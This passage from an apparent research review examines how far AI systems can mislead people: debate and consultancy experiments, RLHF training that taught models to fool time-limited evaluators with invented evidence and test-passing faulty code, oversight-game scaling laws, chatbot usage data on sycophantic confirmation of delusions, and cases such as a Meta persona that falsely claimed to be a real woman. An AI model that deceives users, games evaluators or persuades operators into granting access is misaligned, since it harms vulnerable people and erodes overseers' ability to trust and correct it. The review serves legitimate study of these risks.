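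| What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debate result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 with one adviser. Of the 92, 53 ended up right, and 92 people guessing at random would do that well fairly often. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

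The single-adviser result is weak evidence of how many people the adviser misled. The average barely moved, but the adviser argued for the true statement as often as for the false one, so it could have corrected many people and misled about as many.

When several human judges reached a verdict by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This supports the idea that a questioner who can consult others is harder to mislead. Groups of weaker AI models did not improve significantly with any of the methods. Among single model judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

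The judge's existing beliefs also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than a single adviser, and the benefit was largest for people with mainstream views. A single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates about detective-style stories, and judges' accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to do better, but no style of reasoning protected them from arguments built to exploit their biases.

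### Whether a stronger adviser does more harm

If the relative claim is right, the same judge should make more mistakes when the adviser is more capable. Khan and colleagues tested this by using language models of different strengths as the single adviser. According to the paper *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

A judge can agree with a stronger adviser more often without becoming less accurate. Suppose an adviser who is right half the time convinces the judge in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The judge then answers 80% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, or 70% overall. If a stronger adviser raised both rates of agreement by 10 points, her accuracy would still be 70%. If it raised them to 85% and 60%, her accuracy would fall to 62.5%. So if accuracy fell,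 the stronger adviser must have increased agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, possibly because even weak advisers are fairly convincing when they are right, which leaves stronger ones little room to improve.

This result is the closest to a direct confirmation of the relative claim, and it involved early 2024 language models, which were not superhuman persuaders. But the researchers assigned each model the answer it had to defend, so the result shows how a wider gap affects the judge when the adviser argues for a falsehood. It doesn't show how often a stronger model would choose to do that.

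A wide gap can also help the judge if the stronger party is on her side. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of that model (the critic) agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. In three of the five model pairings, judges were more accurate when they saw the critic's response as well as the proposer's defense than when they saw the defense alone. In those three, adding the critic cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

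The gap in problem-solving ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit from a critic. The critic helped in one pairing where the stronger model solved 73.7% of the problems and the judge 65.2%. It made no difference in another where the gap was wider, at 65.2% and 52.0%. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the two pairings that did not benefit, judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had given its opinion. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

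One round of criticism worked about as well as a full debate. An ordinary user could try this by asking a second chatbot to look for errors in the first one's answer, but she would also have to check what the second one said.

### Ten minutes to find the error

In the debate and consultancy experiments, researchers deliberately had someone argue for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can make a model more misleading without anyone intending it. That training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has two steps. A program learns to predict which answers people will rate highly, and the model then learns to produce answers that the program scores well.

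Wen and colleagues applied it to two small open models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the answers, with more money for correct judgements. Readers had the full passage but only three minutes per question. An average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and would take a quarter of an hour to read properly. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

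| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; matching people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading; matching chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks after training, but people approved their answers more often. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in approval, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the task) made more errors after training.

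The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the reading model often revealed its errors by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or by inventing evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented statistics sounded authoritative, and it picked out fragments of the passage that a hurried reader checking the evidence could take as support for the wrong answer.

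The programming model's mistakes also became harder to find. Before training, its faulty programs usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one example, evaluators found it harder to fault the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, than the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on the tests that it had learned to pass.

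These results are hard to reconcile with the strict threshold claim. The models were small even for 2024, but once they were trained, attentive people accepted most of their wrong answers to the reading questions. Time seems to have been an important part of the gap, because other people had worked out the correct answers from the same passages without a time limit.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell from their study whether experts would have been harder to mislead. The misleading answers also seem to result from what the training rewarded. A model rewarded for being correct instead of for seeming correct misled people far less often.

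### Weaker reviewers who catch mistakes

People can sometimes correct an answerer that outperforms them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the checks that courts make before ruling against a defendant who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. Reviewers working with the AI caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and did better than the AI alone on most requirements.

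This is a problem for the simplest version of the relative claim, that the less able party is always at the mercy of the more able one. But these were the easiest conditions for checking, because the reviewers had a list of specific requirements and the AI made ordinary mistakes without defending them.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten sets of human decisions and gives a sense of how much harm ordinary mistakes do. It compares people who had AI advice, people who had none, and a system in which a person and an AI decided separately and another person broke ties. Based on the differences between its estimates, AI advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the advice was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The main problem was that people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them.

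The form of the help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined how people checked factual claims with an AI assistant in the cases where the AI was least confident. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was about the same with the evidence (64.0%) as without it (61.5%). The kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. A questioner who gets sources without a conclusion may therefore be safer than one who gets a confident answer, although carefully selected evidence can also mislead, as it did Wen's readers.

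### Deception chess

In 2023, members of an AI safety forum tried the experiment with chess. A weak player faced a computer program that would normally beat him, while three stronger players advised him in a group chat. One adviser wanted him to win and two wanted him to lose, but he did not know which was which. Chess suits this experiment because a powerful program can grade every suggestion afterwards.

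The organiser roughly estimated the first player's rating at 800 to 900, his advisers' at 1500 to 1600, and the program's at 1200 to 1300. A player rated 400 points below his opponent should score about 9%, but the first player won. His advisers still deceived him, since after the game he put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had saved him from a mistake by arguing against a poor queen move that the honest adviser recommended. The honest adviser also suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this too suspicious to follow.

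The second player was new to chess and had three advisers rated around 1900 on a popular chess website, two of whom were liars. He lost because of a mistake on move 22, when one of the liars urged him to capture a rook and the honest adviser called it a horrible blunder. Short of time, the player took the rook at once. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying, and had not realised that there were two liars.

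The organiser of that game also noticed that, with a novice, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They fell back on general principles, and the honest one found it harder to justify his suggestions. A wide gap could plausibly cause harm in this way. A novice can't follow the details that separate a good argument from a bad one, and once the advisers leave them out, honest and dishonest advice sound alike.

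The organiser ran only two games, too few to establish any of this. One win in two games is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and the size of the gap, so nobody can say which of these mattered. The novice kept misreading chess notation, which the organiser regarded as an unwanted complication. A commenter replied that confusion and lack of time are part of being the weaker party, and that a fair test should include them.

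Chess is also easier for the judge in one respect, because he sees how each suggestion works out over the following moves and can stop trusting an adviser whose suggestions go badly. Someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years.

### Oversight skill as a rating

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of catching a stronger AI depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games (Debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames) in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, the Houdini. From the results, they rated each model's skill at each game, once as Guard and once as Houdini. The difference between the opposing Guard's and Houdini's ratings gives the chance of winning, by the same formula as the toy rating model earlier in this report.

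They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect skill at any game to stay flat while a model's general ability is too low for it to play at all, rise steadily with ability after that, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses, for example, would always draw. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

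An answerer's skill at misleading stays flat along the lower plateau and starts to rise once the model is able to play the game. That point doesn't depend on how well the best humans play, so the plateau doesn't support the threshold claim. The upper plateau limits the relative claim, since a wider gap does no harm when the questioner can already check answers perfectly, as with a sudoku.

In the game Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer among them, who lies to avoid suspicion. Models with higher general ability were better at lying and at detecting lies, and detection improved faster as ability rose. In Debate, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters were no more successful. That is partly because the two debaters' arguments offset each other, so the result doesn't show how a judge would fare against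 a single strong adviser.

The study's best-known numbers are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. At that gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight is 51.7% for Debate and 13.5% for Mafia. These estimates are for a chain of overseers rather than one judge facing one answerer. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and the number of links is chosen to give the best odds. Every link has to hold, so two links that each hold 80% of the time give only a 64% chance overall.

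The 51.7% success rate in Debate is close to useless, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The lower figure for Mafia, 13.5%, reflects some real skill, since villagers who played at random would almost never win. Both figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. All of the players were models, so the results don't measure how often an AI would mislead a person.

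### Judges who expect deception

The people in these experiments were also warier than ordinary users usually are. Debate judges knew that one side was wrong, Wen's evaluators earned more for spotting errors, and the chess players knew that some of their advisers were lying. The experiments may therefore understate how often ordinary users would accept a wrong answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on this. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded the student in the fifth.

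| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, students didn't learn to distrust an assistant that had been wrong every time. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The consent form had told them the study involved some deception, but such a general warning may not have made them suspect the assistant. A better test would tell half the participants plainly that the assistant might be lying.

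Students relied heavily on the AI from the start, before it had shown them anything. The radiologists who trusted a sham product, by contrast, had seen it give ten correct suggestions. The students' reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

Real chatbots are right far more often than an assistant that is always wrong, which gives users more reason to trust them but fewer chances to learn when not to. If one answer in fifty is wrong and users never find out which, their experience is almost the same as with a perfect answerer. Real users can also look things up, which people in these experiments couldn't, and doing so should make them harder to mislead.

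Jones and colleagues found one sign that knowledge helps. Advisers who argued for the truth did better than those who argued for a falsehood only when the participant had been very confident of her original answer. Otherwise, true and false arguments worked about equally well, as the relative claim would predict for people who can't tell them apart. But confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. When the researchers piloted the questions on 90 other students, average confidence was 64% and only 47% of the answers were right.

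## Records of mass use, and what small rates mean at scale

Experiments can't show how often an answerer misleads people who ask their own questions, unpaid and in private. The companies that run chatbots hold records of those conversations, and two have published estimates. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of mental illness or dependence.

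| Company and unit | Sign | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, per conversation | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Anthropic, per conversation | User seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Anthropic, per conversation | User seems to have acted against her own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| OpenAI, per weekly user | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400 |
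| OpenAI, per weekly user | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, or 1 in 670 |
| OpenAI, per weekly user | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, or 1 in 670 |

The two companies' rates can't be compared directly, because one counted conversations and the other counted people. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week, and 0.048% of conversations show signs of a distorted belief. About 0.48% of users would show those signs each week if each affected person did so only once, or 0.048% if the same people did so every time. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately, so we can't tell from their data which is closer.

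### What the companies counted

Two of the four people who wrote the Claude study listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The study is about "situational disempowerment", which is broader than manipulation. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. In the study's example, an AI leads someone to believe that a forest full of endangered species is degraded scrubland, which counts as disempowerment whether or not the AI meant to mislead.

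Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe potential to distort beliefs meant that the AI had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

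The first stage kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. In the second, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts as agreement when one grades a conversation "moderate" and the other "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. They regard the figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because many people who act on bad advice never come back to say so.

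OpenAI's figures describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Some users may have been psychotic long before they opened the app. The company also warns that its detection system must accept some false alarms to find rare cases. Out of a million weekly users, 0.07% is 700 people. If the system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI cautions that its estimates "may change materially".

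The company also tested how the model replied to such users. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because its models handled them badly, and it notes in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the old failure rate by the number of users who showed signs of psychosis would therefore give a meaningless result.

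Neither company has measured how many people its chatbot has misled. Both counted signs in conversations, but the signs don't prove manipulation. Counting them one message at a time can also miss signs that are spread across many messages. OpenAI acknowledged this in a later post and said that risks that only become clear over time remain difficult to recognise.

### Agreement rather than argument

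Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with them. The next most common way was false precision, meaning a definite answer about something nobody could know, while fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Some already suspected that people were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

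This is awkward for a version of the relative claim that rests on knowledge. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her knows much more about him than the chatbot, which has only her account. It can still mislead her, because its verdict sounds authoritative and neither of them can check what he is thinking. Its knowledge of psychology may make the verdict more convincing, but does not make up for never having met him.

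The evidence is stronger for the questioner's side of the gap. Signs of harm were more common when the user was in distress, depended on Claude, was emotionally attached to it or treated it as an authority. Attachment and deference were most strongly linked to harm that seemed to have happened. However, the same model graded the user's condition and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have received high grades on both.

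The rate also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. Answers about software are also the easiest to check, since a program that doesn't run is visibly wrong, though people seldom ask a programming assistant for judgments about their personal relationships.

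In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with at least a moderate potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own, often because they already regretted it. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so a company that relied on ratings to find misleading answers would miss them.

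Training on those ratings might make the problem worse, as happened with the simulated users described earlier. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. On 360 prompts written to invite harmful replies, picking the replies it scored highest didn't change the share of harmful ones much. So this part of the training didn't seem to cause the problem, but it didn't correct it either.

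### What one in 10,000 means

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is lower than any in the table above, but among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, it comes to 120,000 people.

Over a year, the total stays at 120,000 if the answerer misleads the same people each week, but reaches about 6.2 million if it misleads a new group every week. The published rates can be multiplied in the same way, though the totals carry the uncertainty of the rates. The technology newsletter Platformer applied OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users of October 2025 and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with a possibly unhealthy attachment. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

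Suppose an answerer has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of misleading the classical oracle's gatekeeper. If it instead talks to 10,000 users, with the same chance of misleading each one, the chance that it misleads none of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that it misleads at least one is about 63%.

Someone who tested this answerer on a single guard would almost certainly call it safe, but someone who watched its users would probably find a victim. This contrast can come from the number of users alone, even if the answerer never improves and everyone is equally easy to mislead, so it doesn't depend on either the threshold claim or the relative claim. If ordinary users are easier to mislead than the guard, as the relative claim implies, the contrast is even greater.

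The guard's advantage depends on his having few conversations. If he talked to the oracle every day for a year, with the same risk each time, his total risk would rise to 3.6%. After 10,000 conversations it would reach 63%. This arithmetic ignores that he would probably get warier after the first clumsy attempt.

### What users of one model share

The 63% figure assumes that each user's chance of being misled is independent of everyone else's. But users of the same chatbot talk to copies of the same model, and its mistakes tend to recur. If 10,000 people ask the same question, at one extreme the answerer has a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of misleading each person. At the other extreme, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the model has a false belief about the subject that misleads all of them.

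| | Separate errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people misled | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one person is misled | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance that more than ten people are misled | About 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |
| Worst plausible outcome | A handful of people | All 10,000 |

Both cases have the same average number of victims, but the second almost always has none and occasionally has 10,000. Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. A model that agrees too readily does so with everybody, but this misleads only users who bring it a false belief. About 60% of the conversations in the Anthropic study ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a change to that model would have reached most users at about the same time.

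Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. A fault in the new models may have contributed, but the rise took months, and such a fault should show up at once. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

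Shared errors also make it harder to get a second opinion. Two friends who ask the same chatbot about a tax rule may get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation. The study's method has the same weakness, because one Anthropic model graded conversations with others. If Opus and Sonnet have the same wrong information about a medicine, Opus will grade Sonnet's answer as accurate, so the study is better at finding extravagant delusions than plausible mistakes.

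On the other hand, a company can correct a shared error in one place, while no one can correct all of a country's con artists at once. OpenAI estimated that a single update reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But an operator could also slant the answers for everyone at once.

### Whether anybody is listening

A persuasive AI can't influence people who ignore it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to change views they already hold. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion, for good or bad purposes, for the foreseeable future.

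Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk with a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to take part in a conversation with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 extra supporters for a policy.

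Their survey experiments avoided this difficulty by paying people to take part. A chat with Claude raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition fees by about 13 percentage points, and a three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect. A month later, both effects had fallen to about 5 points. The team then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%.

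Chen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ordinary video advertising $100. They reach this result by assuming that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect outside the survey, the lowest figure any expert gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through the survey platform engaged with it more readily than people recruited through Meta.

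The objection seems right about political campaigns. Campaigns also face opponents who can buy the same AI and answer their arguments, and the effects of a single conversation mostly fade within months. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They expect AI to do more to reinforce what people already see and do than to change it.

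But chatbot users come with their own questions, so a chatbot doesn't have to find an audience as a campaign does. In Chen's experiments, the typical paid participant sent four messages. In one group of Claude conversations with severe potential for harm, unpaid users who believed they were being persecuted exchanged 30 to 50 or more messages with it. Paid experiments overstate how long people will listen to somebody else's cause, but may understate how long they will talk about their own troubles.

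The forecast that AI will mostly reinforce existing beliefs is also less comforting outside politics. Making a voter a little surer of her party changes little, but a man who becomes certain that his neighbours are spying on him may confront them. An answerer can therefore do harm by strengthening a belief someone already holds, and no persuasion experiment has tested a belief like this man's.

Companies that run chatbots face little of the exposure problem. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that companies have a growing incentive to build commercial influence into conversations people are already having. In their experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, so the influence reached people who had come to do something else. But an operator still can't decide what people ask about,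 so it can slant an answer about mortgages only when someone asks about them.

### Three different harms

"Manipulation risk" can mean many small errors, severe harm to a few people, or an operator who gives an oracle power it shouldn't have. How well the average person can resist a misleading answer matters a lot for the first, less for the second, and hardly at all for the third.

Small errors add up across users, so the average is the right thing to look at. Suppose that slightly slanted advice about insurance costs one user in a hundred $5. Among 1.2 billion users, 12 million people would lose $60 million in total, and none of them would have much reason to complain. If people got better at spotting such advice and half as many accepted it, the loss would halve. The Anthropic study provides little evidence about this harm, because it grades a failure to correct a mistaken statistic as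 "mild" and its main results cover only the moderate and severe grades. The exposure objection is also weakest here, because the users have asked for the advice.

Severe harm depends on the people with the weakest defences. In the toy model earlier, listeners' defences averaged 1600 with a standard deviation of 200, so about one person in 160 fell below 1100. If everyone above the average gained 200 points, perhaps from courses on checking AI answers that mainly attract careful people, the average would rise by 100 points, but just as many people would be below 1100. A public education campaign could therefore raise average defences without preventing any of the worst cases.

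Different people also belong to that group at different times. About one Claude conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and the crises included bereavement, illness, abuse and financial collapse. Someone who normally checks everything may stop checking in the month after a death. If so, a list of vulnerable people can't protect this group, and the answerer has to notice the crisis during the conversation.

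The classical fear concerns the operator who can release the oracle, connect it to something important or act on its advice, rather than the average or weakest person. If one carefully chosen person has that authority, even a wholly defenceless public wouldn't add to this danger. The exposure objection doesn't apply to the operator, whose job is to talk to the machine. The threshold claim is most plausible in this setting, and the usage records provide almost no evidence about it.

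However, the number of operators matters. Suppose that 10,000 engineers, administrators and bank employees could each give an AI some access it shouldn't have, and that it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of persuading each of them. The chance that at least one would agree is again 63%. As more people in positions of authority rely on chatbots, the classical risk starts to resemble the risk to the public, except that it depends on whichever person with access is easiest to persuade.

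The public's defences also matter if the operator itself seeks power. Nyhan and colleagues think that some of AI's largest political effects will come from states that control its development and build their preferred narratives into the models. Such a government doesn't need an oracle that can outwit a guard, or even one that changes many minds in a single conversation, because its citizens will keep asking it questions.

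## Case reports of people misled by chatbots

Doctors' case reports, press investigations and court filings describe who a small number of the affected people were and what happened to them afterwards. Company records give rates but leave out these details. The individual cases help show how little ability an answerer needs for someone to believe it, and whether the people who believed it were the ones who knew least.

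### ELIZA and LaMDA

ELIZA, which ran on a mainframe at MIT in the 1960s, was probably the weakest program that people have ever taken seriously as a conversation partner. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because he needed a conversation where one party "doesn't have to know everything" (quoted in Mental Floss). A therapist who answers a statement with a question sounds attentive, so the role hid the program's ignorance.

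ELIZA's users included MIT students, Weizenbaum's colleagues and his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote him as surprised by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. After a few exchanges with ELIZA, the secretary asked him to leave the room. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists other reactions from his 1976 book. Some therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum concluded that brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a line reprinted in *The Therapist That Was Never Alive*.

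All of these users knew far more than ELIZA, so a gap in knowledge can't explain their reactions. But they were mistaken about what the program was, and ELIZA asserted so little that it could hardly have given anyone a false answer about a rash or a loan. Weizenbaum also reported anecdotes instead of counting reactions, and the secretary may have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when writing a diary.

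Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was better placed than most people to understand the chatbot he was talking to. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he worked on responsible AI and began chatting with LaMDA, a language model for dialogue, in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. His concern grew when it talked about its rights and personhood. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published in the Washington Post, made public his belief that LaMDA was sentient. He told the newspaper that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

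Google put Lemoine on leave and, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot*, later fired him. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that Google suspended him partly for hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

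Knowing that LaMDA was a computer program did not protect Lemoine, even though LaMDA was weak by today's standards. His technical training gave him no way to check whether it was sentient, because there is no agreed test for sentience. His questions may also have shaped the answers. The transcript in Lemoine (2022), *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, combines several chat sessions and includes edited versions of his prompts, though he did not edit LaMDA's replies. In it, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees. This is a poor test, because a model that tends to agree with its user will say yes whether or not it is true.

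His internal report was more cautious than the headlines. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quotes him writing that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point".

### An invitation to New York

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger that he took for a woman in New York. Horwitz (2025) investigated the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. During romantic chats, the chatbot repeatedly assured Wongbandue that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that he fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, injuring his head and neck. He died three days later.

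The gap here came mostly from illness and loneliness. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. According to Longreads, he declined mentally afterwards and came to rely on Facebook for most of his social life. He had also recently got lost on a walk, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*. The chatbot needed little skill to deceive him, since it only had to deny being a machine and invent an address.

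His wife and daughter gave him the kind of second opinion that is supposed to protect people, but they could not stop him. His wife was alarmed when he started packing, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that his daughter pleaded with him to stay at home.

Reporters have established more about this case than about most others like it. The messages survive, the chatbot falsely claimed to be a real woman, and the man set out to meet her. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. Its guidelines allowed chatbots to claim they were real people.

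### Delusions in people with no known illness

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful medical account of a chatbot-linked delusion in Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She had worked with language models, though not chatbots, and knew how they functioned. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, but had never had psychosis before, a state in which a person loses touch with reality.

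After 36 hours without sleep, a woman began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed online traces of his life and described "digital resurrection tools" that could create something like him. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him.

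Ms. A recovered within a week. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by then, and she found it "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, but they conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped form the first delusion. Live Science cites Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist, who thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

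The gap between her and the chatbot came from her lack of sleep, her grief and her state of mind. She knew how language models worked, and the chatbot had given her the correct answer. This fits the idea that a person's defences against manipulation change from week to week.

Other clinical reports also describe something besides the chatbot:

- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It falsely told her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. When her parents took her to hospital, she also had a fever and hadn't slept for days.
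- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose mania doctors traced to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.
- *Machine Madness* (2025) concerns a patient who used AI often at work and also had a substance-induced psychosis.

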